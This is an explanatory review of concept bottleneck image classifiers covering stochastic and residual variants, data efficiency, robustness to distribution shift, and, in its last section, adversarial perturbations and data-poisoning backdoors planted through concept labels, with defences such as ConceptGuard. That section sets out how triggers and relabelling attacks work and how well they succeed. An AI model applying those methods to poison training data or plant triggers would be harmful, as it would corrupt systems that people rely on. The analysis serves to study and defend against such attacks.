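A developer can add dependencies between concepts to a trained bottleneck model without retraining it. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, freeze the model, use its concept logits as the means and train only a small module that supplies the covariance matrix. A second version also simulates corrections during training by fixing a random set of concepts at their true values.

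The table shows their results on CUB with a global matrix. The last two columns give the average accuracy as the number of corrected concepts rises from 0 to all 112, and the training time.

| Model | Species accuracy, no corrections | Average over corrections | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, hard | 67.4% | 95.5% | 120 minutes |
| Stochastic, from scratch | 65.5% | 96.7% | 136 minutes |
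| Post-hoc | 68.4% | 96.8% | 12 minutes |
| Post-hoc, with practice corrections | 68.2% | 97.0% | 235 minutes |

The 12 minutes don't include training the original model. With that included, training takes about as long as training a stochastic model from scratch, so the method saves time only if the original already exists. The averages also don't show how performance depends on the number of corrections, which matters to users. The basic post-hoc version did worse than the fully trained stochastic model after only a few corrections, and the version with practice corrections overtook the stochastic model in species accuracy only after about 20.

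Hoffmann and colleagues also point out that switching off the module restores the original model's predictions exactly. A hospital could keep using a model that a regulator had approved and turn on the module only where the rules allow. The researchers tested the method on one dataset, so its benefits elsewhere are uncertain.

### Different kinds of relation

A covariance doesn't distinguish between two concepts that usually occur together and two concepts where one implies the other. *ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns separate strengths for co-occurrence, implication and exclusion. For example, "black wing" and "black back" might co-occur, "spotted wing" implies "patterned wing", and "solid wing" excludes "spotted wing".

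The model also estimates how uncertain each concept is, and uses this to control how much influence it has. For each concept, it adds up the evidence for presence, E⁺, and absence, E⁻, from the related concepts, giving less weight to uncertain ones. It then moves the concept's probability p towards the proportion of evidence in favour:

new p = p + s(q − p), where q = E⁺/(E⁺ + E⁻)

The step size s grows with the amount of evidence and with the uncertainty of the concept being updated. Suppose "yellow crown" has a probability of 0.45, all the evidence favours presence, and s is 0.2. One update raises the probability to 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.56. The model repeats the update five or ten times, then restores part of the original prediction if that prediction was confident and there was little related evidence.

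The implication rule departs from strict logic. If "dog" implies "animal", the formula also treats the absence of a dog as evidence that there is no animal, although there could be a cat. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies a valid form of the rule, where switching off "animal" also switches off "dog" and every other concept below "animal" in the hierarchy. A user can then remove a group of wrong concepts with one correction.

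Sui and colleagues tested recovery by replacing a growing share of the concept predictions with either 0.5 or the opposite answer. They averaged accuracy over three datasets and over all replacement shares, from 0% to 100%.

| Model | Concepts, missing | Label, missing | Concepts, reversed | Label, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, joint | 58.6% | 70.5% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Stochastic | 61.1% | 38.5% | 56.4% | 36.1% |
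| ReCBM | 86.6% | 73.7% | 76.0% | 57.6% |

These results overstate how well ReCBM would find and repair its own mistakes, because the test marked every damaged value as completely uncertain. ReCBM had also been trained on reversed concepts marked in this way. The test does show that the model can often recover a value once something has identified it as unreliable. This could help someone who can see that a prediction is doubtful but doesn't know the right answer, such as when a wing is partly hidden.

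Task accuracy depended heavily on limiting the influence of unreliable concepts. On images of white blood cells with half the concepts reversed, the full model had an accuracy of 76.0%. Accuracy fell to 14.7% when every concept could influence the others regardless of its uncertainty, and to 13.9% without any relations between concepts.

### When the concept set is incomplete

Correlations between the named concepts can't supply information that is missing from all of them. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* therefore adds 20 unnamed yes-or-no variables to the joint distribution. These variables form a side channel. Correcting a named concept also updates the unnamed variables that vary with it, which doesn't happen in most side-channel designs.

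The table shows task accuracy on the full datasets and on versions with only 22 of the 112 bird concepts or 9 of the 85 animal concepts (AwA2).

| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
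| No bottleneck | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |

The unnamed variables helped greatly when concepts were missing and very little otherwise. On AwA2 with nine concepts, a linear classifier given the concepts' true values was only 76.2% accurate, so much of the model's accuracy must have come from information outside the named concepts.

To keep corrections useful, training adds a loss that penalizes label errors when all the named concepts are set to their true values. This mattered most when the side channel was large. With 500 unnamed variables, correcting the bird concepts raised task accuracy substantially if the model was trained with this loss, but barely changed it otherwise.

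Updating the unnamed variables works only if the covariance matrix links them to the concepts, and correlation across the dataset doesn't guarantee such a link. Body and crown colour are correlated across all birds, but if g predicts both well from a clear photograph, the remaining errors may be unrelated. In that case, the two predicted means rise and fall together from image to image, but the covariance for each image stays near zero, so correcting one colour would have little effect on the other.

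### Directed causal links

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* describes Causal Concept Graph Models, a 2025 design that arranges concepts in a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, so an intervention spreads along the arrows. Covariances, by contrast, have no direction, so correcting either of two related concepts affects the other.

The right choice depends on what the user means by changing a concept. In a hypothetical group of patients, half have cartilage loss, which causes the joint space to narrow. The joint space is narrow in 90% of patients with cartilage loss and 10% of those without it.

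| What the user does | Probability of cartilage loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Reports that the joint space is narrow | 90% |
| Asks what would happen if something else narrowed the joint space | 50% |

A radiologist who corrects a wrong prediction supplies evidence about the patient, so the second row applies and the model should update causes as well as effects. A model that passed corrections only along the arrows, from cause to effect, would fail to update the causes. The third row concerns a change in the world, which requires causal knowledge. Havasi and colleagues say that their autoregressive model can't answer questions about such changes because it captures only statistical relations. A causal graph can answer them if its arrows are right, but concept labels alone often can't establish an arrow's direction, because the same correlation can arise whichever way the arrow points.

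### When learned correlations mislead

A correlation that helps with typical birds can cause errors with unusual ones. For example, SUB, a set of generated images by Bader and colleagues, includes a blue jay with a yellow crown. A stochastic model might correctly predict that the bird's body isn't yellow, giving "yellow body" a logit of −1.5 (a probability of 0.18), but miss the yellow crown, giving it a logit of −1. If both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.8, and the user's correction raises the crown's logit to 1.5, then the body's logit becomes −1.5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 0.5, a probability of 0.62. Correcting the crown has made the body prediction wrong, whereas the basic model would have left it unchanged.

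The user can then correct the body too, but has to notice that it changed. A global covariance matrix makes this kind of error more likely because it applies the same relations between concepts to every image. A separate matrix for each image could weaken the link for an unusual bird, but only if the training data included enough such birds.

The standard tests can't show how serious this problem is. CUB and AwA2 label concepts by class, and the same classes appear in training and testing. The correlations between concepts therefore hold almost perfectly, which favours models that use them. When a real user corrects a young bird's wing colour to "brown", the model could also shift its other concepts towards a different species.

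Even on AwA2, the first corrections slightly lowered the concept scores of both the stochastic and the residual stochastic model before further corrections raised them. The experiment chose concepts at random and used the percentile rule for corrected logits, so many of the "corrections" probably confirmed predictions that were already right and moved related concepts in the wrong direction. This could explain the drop without misleading correlations.

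Users' mistakes can spread in the same way, and *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* leaves the handling of uncertain corrections to future work. A developer could measure both risks by entering true and false corrections on images like those in SUB and counting how many correct predictions change. An interface can also highlight every concept whose prediction changed after a correction, so the user can restore any predictions that were right.

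## Do concept labels save training data or help when the data change?

Besides making predictions easier to understand, concept labels might reduce the amount of training data a model needs and help it stay accurate when the data change. For example, a model that learns ten findings from every x-ray might need fewer x-rays, and a model that recognises birds by their wings and beaks might still work when the backgrounds change. The evidence for both benefits is mixed.

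### Fewer x-rays, but not fewer bird photographs

To measure data efficiency, Koh and colleagues retrained their models on random subsets of the data. On the knee x-rays (OAI), the sequential model needed only about 25% of the training set, or about 5,300 x-rays with concept labels, to match a standard model trained on all 21,340 x-rays without those labels.

Each x-ray with concept labels replaces four without them, so the bottleneck model saves money if labelling ten concepts on one x-ray costs less than obtaining and grading three more. Koh and colleagues point out that new medical examples can require invasive procedures, while a doctor already looking at an image can add annotations at little extra cost.

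The 25% figure is less impressive than it sounds. With all the data, the sequential model's grade error was only about 0.02 lower than the standard model's. Quadrupling the sequential model's data reduced its error by no more than that, and when error falls this slowly, a small difference in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in data. The training set also has about nine x-rays per patient. If Koh and colleagues sampled x-rays rather than patients, a random quarter would still include roughly 90% of the patients. In that case, a hospital couldn't conclude that it needs to recruit only a quarter as many people.

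On the bird photographs (CUB), concept labels saved little training data. The standard and joint models were more accurate than the other two at every training set size, and the joint model was slightly more accurate than the standard model only on the smaller subsets.

The difference is probably due to how much information the concept labels add to the class labels. A four-level arthritis grade contains at most 2 bits, so ten findings recorded separately for each knee add much more information about that knee. A species label contains up to 7.6 bits (log₂ 200), and the species-wide concept labels add no information about the individual photograph, only a table of which species share which properties. This table is most useful when there are few photographs per species, because a "black wing" detector can learn from all the black-winged species.

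When training data are scarce, models with a side channel that bypasses the concepts may be more accurate than strict bottleneck models. Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, trained models on small subsets of the CUB bird images and of artificial images of coloured shapes. Models with a side channel were generally more accurate than both a plain bottleneck model and a standard network. On CUB, though, about half the test images had 15 or more wrong concept predictions even after training on the full dataset, which is no better than predicting that every concept is absent. Accurate concept detection is therefore unlikely to explain the gain on CUB.

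### A calculation for linear models

Koh and colleagues also calculated how much concept labels should help in a simple case where every relation is linear:

c = xB + ε_C and y = cb + ε_Y

The input x consists of d numbers, c consists of k concepts, and the label y is a single number. B and b are fixed weights. The noise ε_C has variance σ_C² for each concept, and the label noise ε_Y has variance σ_Y². An independently trained bottleneck model estimates B and b in two separate regressions, while a standard model estimates the d weights from x to y in a single regression.

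A model's excess error is its mean squared error minus that of the best possible predictor from x. As the number of training examples n goes to infinity,

excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

The standard model estimates d weights from labels that contain both kinds of noise, so its excess error is about d(σ_Y² + σ_C²)/n. In the bottleneck model, the label predictor f estimates only k weights and is affected only by the label noise, so it contributes at most about kσ_Y²/n. The concept predictor g contributes about dσ_C²/n. Dividing the bottleneck model's total by the standard model's excess error gives the bound.

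With k = 10 concepts, d = 1,000 input numbers, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is

(0.01 × 1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.1) = 0.11 / 1.1 = 0.10

Excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the bottleneck model needs only about a tenth as many examples to reach the same excess error. Total error improves much less, because it includes an error of 1.1 that no predictor can avoid. With 10,000 examples, the bottleneck model's excess error is about 0.011 instead of 0.11. If the noise levels are swapped, so that σ_Y² = 0.1 and σ_C² = 1, the bound is 0.91 and the concepts save almost no training data. Concept labels therefore help most when the concepts are few and less noisy than the label.

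The proof assumes normally distributed, uncorrelated inputs with equal variances. It also assumes that b and the columns of B have length 1 and that the columns are perpendicular to each other. Photographs meet none of these conditions. A more important assumption is that the concepts contain all the information in the input about the label. If missing concepts add a constant 0.05 to the bottleneck model's error in the example, its excess error is about 110/n + 0.05, compared with 1,100/n for the standard model. The standard model then becomes more accurate at about 20,000 examples.

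*ConceptM³oE* (2026), a study of tissue images, reports that concept labels improved its models when training data were scarce but lost their advantage on the full training set. An incomplete concept set may be one reason, but the paper says only that the benefit depends on the data and the configuration.

Later theory mostly addresses the different question of how one kind of bottleneck model compares with another. *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (2024) proves that a model with labels for only some of its concepts can generalise better than a plain bottleneck model. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* derives a tighter error bound for its own information penalty. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* makes the more general point that a constraint improves the bound only if it reduces the model's effective complexity by more than it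 worsens the fit to the training data. This trade-off explains why a bottleneck can help with 1,000 examples and hurt with 100,000.

### Birds on the wrong backgrounds

Koh and colleagues built the TravelingBirds dataset to test what happens when a misleading clue stops working. They cut each CUB bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a place. In training, each species had its own randomly chosen kind of place, so all robins might appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled the pairings, so robins might all appear on grassy plains. The table compares errors on this test with errors on ordinary CUB photographs.

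| Model | Species error, CUB | Species error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, CUB | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.175 | 0.627 | | |
| Joint | 0.199 | 0.482 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Sequential | 0.243 | 0.496 | 0.034 | 0.072 |
| Independent | 0.240 | 0.482 | 0.034 | 0.072 |

The concepts made the bottleneck models less dependent on the background, so they did much better than the standard model after the shuffle. However, they still misidentified about half the birds, and their concept errors roughly doubled.

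Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to species sharing concepts. A standard network can identify a robin by learning one background. Their concept list includes only properties found in at least ten species, so photographs of black wings show at least ten unrelated kinds of place. In the training images, the background still determines the species and therefore every concept. But a "black wing" detector that relied on backgrounds would have to learn all those kinds of place instead of the single pattern of the wing.

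This protection disappears if a concept occurs in only one species, or if the species that share it also share a background. For example, if every bird with webbed feet appears over water, the detector may rely on the water to predict "webbed feet", as other detectors rely on correlated features. Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

A concept list can include the misleading clue. Waterbirds is a dataset in which waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) trained models on it with concepts for both the birds and the backgrounds. Retraining a linear model with only the bird concepts raised accuracy on the two worst-affected groups by 13.3 and 13.1 percentage points, and overall accuracy by 3.8 points. Deleting the weights for background concepts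 without retraining raised accuracy on landbirds over water by 39.7 points but lowered it on waterbirds over water by 53.2 points, because the model had learned to rely on the water.

Choosing concepts from expert knowledge is one way to keep such clues out. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024) takes its concepts from medical documents. It tests its models on datasets where a clue such as the hospital or the patient's race helps predict the diagnosis in the training images but is misleading in the test images. These models were more robust than fine-tuned vision transformers.

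Results are less favourable when the images change in other ways. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, used an image generator to make random changes to artificial bird pictures. A post-hoc bottleneck model changed its answer more often than a standard classifier with the same backbone at every strength of change, but only the difference from switching five of the generator's 15 concepts remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Changing the answer in that case may not be a fault, since a bird with five different attributes may well belong to another species. On RIVAL-10, which has ten broad object classes, neither model's answers changed much.

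### Adapting the bottleneck to new images

A developer can also adjust a bottleneck model after the images change. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, give three reasons a model may need this. Noise or blur can distort the concept scores. The scores can be right, but f can give weight to the wrong concepts, such as the background. The concept list can also lack a concept that the new images require.

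The CONDA method has a step for each problem and needs no labels for the new images. It first gives each new image a provisional class, using whichever of two classifiers is more confident. The classifiers are a linear probe trained on the original images and a zero-shot classifier, which compares the image with the class names and needs no training on the task.

CONDA then adjusts the concept vectors so that images in each provisional class get concept scores like those of that class in training. Suppose crows averaged 2 for "black wing" and gulls averaged 0, both with a variance of 1. If fog lowers a crow's score to 1, it is equally far from both averages. The step minimises log(D_own/D_other), where D_own is the squared distance from the image's scores to the average for its provisional class, and D_other is the mean squared distance to the averages for the other classes, both adjusted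 for variance. Moving the crow's score from 1 to 1.8 lowers this value from log(1/1) = 0 to log(0.04/3.24) ≈ −4.4. The next step retrains f on the provisional classes, and the last adds new concept vectors.

Choi and colleagues tested CONDA on three kinds of bottleneck with machine-made concepts. The "learned" concepts are vectors fitted for accuracy during training, without names given in advance. The table shows average accuracy on the changed images before and after adaptation. The changes are added noise, blur and similar damage in the two CIFAR datasets, different surroundings in Waterbirds and Metashift, and tissue slides from a different hospital in Camelyon17.

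| Images | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Post-hoc | Label-free CBM | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.7% | 84.1% | 82.6% → 84.4% | 81.2% → 84.6% | 89.8% → 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.9% | 55.3% | 51.5% → 53.9% | 52.2% → 54.8% | 72.3% → 70.8% |
| Waterbirds | 61.1% | 54.1% | 32.0% → 60.7% | 46.2% → 62.7% | 45.0% → 61.1% |
| Metashift | 94.7% | 80.4% | 84.5% → 93.7% | 83.7% → 93.9% | 90.5% → 93.8% |
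| Camelyon17 | 84.6% | 93.7% | 89.7% → 91.2% | 91.8% → 93.2% | 95.0% → 92.5% |

Before adaptation, the bottleneck did not consistently protect accuracy when the data changed. The post-hoc model's accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.8% on the original images to 32.0%, which is worse than guessing between two classes. The linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 54.1%.

The adapted models were mostly close in accuracy to the better of the two classifiers that supplied the provisional classes. On Waterbirds, all three were within two points of the zero-shot classifier. CONDA therefore seems largely to transfer those classifiers' predictions into a model with readable concepts. This explains why adaptation lowered accuracy for the learned concepts on three datasets, where the bottleneck model was already more accurate than either classifier. A developer would need some labelled images from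 the new setting to know whether that is the case.

### When corrections stop helping

A radiologist can often read an x-ray that is too noisy for the model, so correcting the model's concepts should be especially useful on unfamiliar images. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that correcting concepts on such images works for standard bottleneck models but is much less effective for models that also use information that bypasses the concepts.

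In a concept embedding model, a correction only chooses between two vectors that the model has computed from the image. Suppose the "absent" vector for "red belly" is (−0.6, 0.2) in a clear photograph, but noise changes it to (−0.1, 0.9). If a user then marks the red belly as absent, f receives (−0.1, 0.9), and it may never have received such a vector in training. The correction is right, but the vector is misleading. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. In a standard model, the same correction always passes on a 0, so correcting every concept removes all the effects of the noise.

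In exchange for this reliability, the standard model loses accuracy when concepts are missing. With only a quarter of the bird concepts, it correctly identified 56.5% of the clean test photographs, compared with 74.4% for the embedding model.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose MixCEM to get both benefits. It gives each concept two fixed vectors that are the same for all images, and adds an image-specific part r(x) whose size depends on how certain the model is:

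vector = fixed vector + (1 − H(p)) r(x)

Here p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its entropy in bits. At p = 0.99, the model keeps 92% of the image-specific part, but at p = 0.7 it keeps only 12%. Training also rewards f for predicting the correct label from only the fixed vectors for the true concepts. Image-specific parts are randomly dropped during training so that f learns to predict without them.

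On clean bird images with a quarter of the concepts, MixCEM and the embedding model were both 74.5% accurate. When random black and white specks covered 5% of the pixels, MixCEM was 29.7% accurate without corrections, compared with 24.1% for the embedding model. Its advantage was larger with corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report an improvement of up to about 48% over the embedding model on noisy animal photographs with a tenth of the concepts. They found similar patterns with blur, lower resolution and other changes.

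As a minimum standard for corrections, they also require a model to be at least as accurate as a predictor that knows only the corrected concepts. MixCEM usually met this standard on noisy images, with exceptions on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA, where the concept labels are unreliable. The other models with side channels usually didn't. MixCEM's safeguard works only if unfamiliar images make the model less certain. If a detector stays confident, the misleading information still reaches f. Corrections also can't help if the image is so damaged that the expert can't recognise the concept.

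Even without leakage, a correction helps only if the label predictor f relies on the right concept. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trained models to predict whether a handwritten digit was even. The digit's colour indicated the right answer in training and the wrong one in testing. All the models failed without corrections, and correcting the colour concept made no difference. Correcting the digit's value raised accuracy to about 90% in the paper's own model, whose f doesn't use colour. The other models gained less because their label predictors had learned the colour shortcut too.

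### Conditions for a benefit

Concept labels are most likely to save data when they vary within a class, are less noisy than the class label and nearly determine it. The x-ray concepts meet these conditions much better than the bird concepts, which are the same for every bird of a species. To help when the images change, the concepts should keep the same relation to the class label, and each should appear against many different backgrounds during training so that the model can't learn to detect a background instead.

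Before paying for a full set of labels, a developer can use a pilot sample to test whether concept labels save training data and whether they help when the data change. Training models with and without concept labels on a quarter, half and all of the sample shows whether the labels' advantage shrinks as the data grow. Holding out every image from one hospital or camera shows whether the advantage remains in a new setting. If experts will correct the concepts, the developer should repeat the second test with corrected values, since corrections that help on familiar images may not help on new ones.

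## Can concept bottleneck models be attacked through their concepts?

An attacker can search for the image change that does the most damage, whereas noise and new backgrounds change images by accident. As with any classifier, the attacker may want a wrong label. In a bottleneck model, the attacker can also target the explanation by changing the predicted concepts without changing the label.

Suppose the crow model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.9 for black wing, 0 for red belly and 0.8 for thick beak. The crow score is 2.7 + 0.8 − 1 = 2.5. If an attacker alters the photograph so that black wing falls to 0.4, the score falls to 1.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 1.0, and the model still predicts "crow" with a probability of 0.73. But its explanation is now of a crow without black wings. The more confident the model is about the label, the more an attacker can change the concepts without changing the label.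 In the x-ray models, ten concepts feed a single grade, so an attacker can also change two concepts in ways that cancel out.

This is the more serious threat to a model chosen for its explanations. Tests of task accuracy can't detect it, and a user who agrees with the label has little reason to check the concepts. Sinha and colleagues give the example of an x-ray altered so that the model predicts the same severity grade but a very high value for bone spurs. A doctor who trusted that value might prescribe expensive drugs or even surgery for a problem the patient doesn't have.

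### Small changes to the image

Sinha and colleagues tested three attacks that search for a barely visible change to the image without changing the predicted label. Erasure removes a detected concept, introduction adds concepts that weren't detected, and confounding does both. They drew 500 test images from each dataset and skipped those where the model already predicted the wrong label or predicted the concepts poorly.

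The table shows how often erasure succeeded. The digit models had 12 concepts, ten for the digit's identity and two for straight and curved lines. On the x-rays, an erasure counted only if the concept's value moved by more than 2, which is about two standard deviations. Hybrid training first trains the concept predictor g alone, then the whole model.

| Training | Digits | Birds (CUB) | Knee x-rays (OAI) |
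|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Robust, joint | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Robust, hybrid | 18% | 23% | 1% |

An attack that didn't target the concepts in the joint models removed at most 4% of them, so changes this small rarely erase a concept by chance. The limit on the size of the changes wasn't on a common scale, so the results are hard to compare across datasets.

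On the bird dataset, introduction attacks added new concepts equal to 30% to 33% of the number first detected, under all three ordinary training schemes. A bird with 12 detected concepts would gain about four and keep nearly all the originals. Confounding attacks were more destructive. In the jointly trained bird model, only a fifth of the concepts detected either before or after the attack were detected both times.

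Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack, because the label's influence on g encourages spurious links between the two. The erasure results fit this, but two details weaken the conclusion. First, the joint bird model that Sinha and colleagues trained gave the concept loss a weight of 0.001, a tenth of what Koh and colleagues used, and got 13% of concepts wrong instead of 3%, so its concepts may have been fragile because they were poorly trained. Second, when the confounding attack targeted all the x-ray concepts at once, it moved them by 1.06 on average in the sequential model but only 0.57 in the joint one.

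### What robust training restores

The defence that Sinha and colleagues propose is a form of adversarial training. At each step, it looks for a slightly altered image x̃ on which g makes large concept errors, and then trains the model to predict the true concepts from that image too:

L = L_Y + λL_C(g(x), c) + αL_C(g(x̃), c)

The first two terms are the joint training objective, and α weights the altered images. The detector for "black wing" therefore has to make the same prediction for each training photograph and any slightly altered version of it.

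Robust training reduced erasure on the birds from 66% to 32% with joint training and from 59% to 23% with the hybrid schedule. It also reduced introduction, but the size of the reduction is unclear because the paper gives 23% for the robust hybrid model in one table and 7% in another.

This made the joint model less accurate on the birds. Its species error rose from 19% to 27%, and its concept error rose from 13% to 19%, which is worse than always answering "absent". The robust model's explanations were steadier, but still poor. On the x-rays, the grade error rose from 0.38 to 0.44, while the concept error fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55.

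The near-perfect x-ray results should also be treated with caution, because doubling the permitted change left erasure in the robust hybrid model at 1%. The model may be robust, or the search may no longer be finding the harmful changes, in which case a better search might succeed. The bird results look more ordinary because erasure rose with the limit. When the limit was two and a half times as large, erasure rose from 23% to 36% in the robust model and from 65% to 99% in the undefended one.

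### Backdoors in the concept labels

An attacker who can alter the training data can also plant a backdoor. The model then behaves normally until a chosen pattern, called the trigger, appears, when it predicts a label that the attacker picked in advance. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, put the trigger in the concepts instead of the image. Their attack, CAT, assumes full access to the training data but changes only a small share of the examples, setting some of their concepts to a fixed pattern and their label to the target class. A second version, CAT+, searches for concepts that make a more effective trigger.

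The trigger used 20 of the 116 concepts in the bird dataset and 17 of the 85 in the animal dataset (AwA). The success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is present.

| Dataset | Examples altered | Task accuracy without trigger, CAT / CAT+ | Success with trigger, CAT / CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | None | 80.7% | |
| Birds | 2% | 80.4% / 80.3% | 24.4% / 77.7% |
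| Birds | 10% | 75.0% / 75.5% | 59.3% / 93.0% |
| Animals | None | 84.7% | |
| Animals | 2% | 83.0% / 82.9% | 31.4% / 25.3% |
| Animals | 10% | 76.1% / 77.0% | 64.8% / 65.3% |

The most worrying figure is the 77.7%, where ordinary accuracy fell by less than half a point. But all these results are for one target class in each dataset, and the choice of class matters a lot. When Lai and colleagues tried 50 different target species with 10% of examples altered, CAT+ succeeded between 0.03% and 95% of the time. The average over the 50 species is 34% for CAT+ and 31% for CAT, so the improved version is barely better in general.

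The claim that the attack is hard to detect is also weaker than it looks. Three computer vision experts tried to pick out 30 poisoned examples among 60, and none was right more than 52% of the time, but they were told not to rely on the images or class labels. Anyone who counted the labels would notice the attack, because an average bird species makes up 0.5% of the data, and relabelling 10% of the examples makes the target species about 21 times as common as it should be. Relabelling 2% makes it five times as common.

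Reading the model's weights might also help, but less reliably. The label predictor f in these tests was a network with a hidden layer, where a planted rule is hard to see. In a linear f, a trigger on one or two concepts would need weights large enough to notice. But a trigger spread over 20 concepts could raise the target's score by 10 with an extra weight of only 0.5 on each.

### How would the trigger reach the bottleneck?

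At deployment, the attacker supplies an image and g predicts the concepts, so nobody outside the system can set 20 of them directly. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this. In their main tests, they ran g on each image and then wrote the trigger into its output. The success rates therefore measure how f reacts to a trigger already in place. Someone with that access could steer the label with ordinary interventions and wouldn't need a backdoor.

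Training doesn't teach g to output the trigger in response to particular images either. The attack poisons randomly chosen examples and leaves their photographs unchanged, so g has no visible cue to learn from.

Lai and colleagues suggest training a separate network to alter an image until g predicts the trigger. In a first demonstration on the birds, the network produced the trigger for 72% of images, and the attack's success fell only from 59% to 53%. The altered images had poor visual similarity to the original photographs, which Lai and colleagues say should be improved. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible from the image, but not that it can be both effective and inconspicuous.

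An attacker can also use a trigger that occurs naturally in photographs. *C² ATTACK* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) changed only the labels of training images that strongly showed a chosen concept, such as water, to a target class. The trained model then tended to predict that class for any image with the concept. With about 1% of the training images relabelled, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and at least 90% of the time on two harder datasets, while ordinary accuracy fell by at most three percentage points.

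Those rates may be inflated. The target class on CIFAR-10 was "airplane", and the trigger concepts included "airplane" and "engine", so a model that hadn't been attacked might give the same answer for many of those images. Ordinary users' images can also contain a natural trigger, and the resulting errors could reveal the pattern. More importantly, Hu and colleagues attacked ordinary classifiers built on CLIP, not bottleneck models. In a bottleneck model with a "water" concept, f could learn the same false rule, and a correct prediction of "water" would then activate it.

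### Defending by majority vote

Existing defences often look for a suspicious patch in the image. When Lai and colleagues ran one of them, Neural Cleanse, on a CAT-poisoned bird model, it flagged two species that were not targets and missed the real one. Some of the same researchers therefore designed ConceptGuard, a defence for the concept layer, in *Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

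ConceptGuard sorts the concepts into m groups by the meaning of their names, trains a separate model on each group, and takes a majority vote. If the trigger is "olive eyes", only the group containing that concept can learn the backdoor, and the others can outvote it. Each trigger concept belongs to one group, so a trigger of t concepts can corrupt at most t votes. Every corrupted vote can take one away from the winning class and give one to the runner-up. Apart from the rule for breaking ties, the prediction is therefore safe if

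t ≤ (N_y − N_r)/2

where N_y is the number of votes for the winner and N_r the number for the runner-up. If four models vote 3 to 1 for crow, the guarantee covers one trigger concept. If they all vote for crow, it covers two.

The tests used four groups for the bird data and six for the animal data, so the guarantee covers triggers of at most two and three concepts, respectively. The triggers tested had 20 and 17 concepts, so the theorem doesn't explain the measured improvements in the next table. The attacker altered 5% of the training examples in these tests.

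| Dataset and attack | Success without defence | Success with ConceptGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, CAT | 44.7% | 11.6% |
| Birds, CAT+ | 89.7% | 17.2% |
| Animals, CAT | 48.2% | 13.7% |
| Animals, CAT+ | 63.8% | 9.2% |

The results depend on the number of groups. With four groups on the animals, CAT succeeded 48.8% of the time, no better than without the defence. With five groups, CAT+ succeeded 67.5% of the time, worse than without it. A developer who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to choose the right number. The paper's comparison across target species doesn't establish whether the defence works, because its figures for models without the defence are unreliable. It lists a CAT+ success rate of 95.11% for species 48 with 5% of examples altered. The earlier paper gives 4.51% for that species and 95.11% for species 52, both with 10% altered.

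The guarantee has two further gaps. First, it limits the effect of the trigger but not the damage from false labels. The attacker also changes class labels, and every group's model trains on them, even if the group has no trigger concepts. Second, the guarantee assumes that only the trigger concepts change at test time, but an altered photograph could change concepts in every group.

ConceptGuard does little harm to accuracy. Without an attack, it raised accuracy on the bird dataset from 81.7% to 83.0%, probably because combining the votes of several models corrects individual models' mistakes. The measured drawback is extra computation, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups.

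Voting also makes users' corrections less effective, which the accuracy figures don't show. The vote can't distinguish a trigger from a truthful correction. If all four models vote for "raven", a birdwatcher who corrects one concept changes at most one vote, so the answer stays "raven" even if that correction should have been enough to change it. Any protection against changes to a few concepts also makes it harder for a user to fix the answer by correcting a few.

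### Is a bottleneck more robust than an ordinary network?

Sinha and colleagues didn't attack an ordinary network for comparison, so we can't tell from their success rates whether concept bottleneck models are easier to attack. The model's structure gives reasons to think they could be easier or harder.

In a strict model with hard concepts, the label can't change unless at least one concept changes too. An attacker who makes the model label a crow as a gull must therefore also change the explanation, and a person might notice. An ordinary network provides no such check. A side channel removes this protection because it can change the label while every named concept stays the same.

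With soft concepts and a linear f, an attacker who can move each concept by at most δ can move the label score by at most δ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The crow model's weights add up to 8, so overturning a score of 2.5 requires moving all three concepts by about 0.31. The leaking cat-and-dog model has weights of +100 and −100 and a score of 2, so moving both concepts by just over 0.01 is enough. Leakage therefore makes the label easier to attack, and the change in the concepts is too small for anyone to see.

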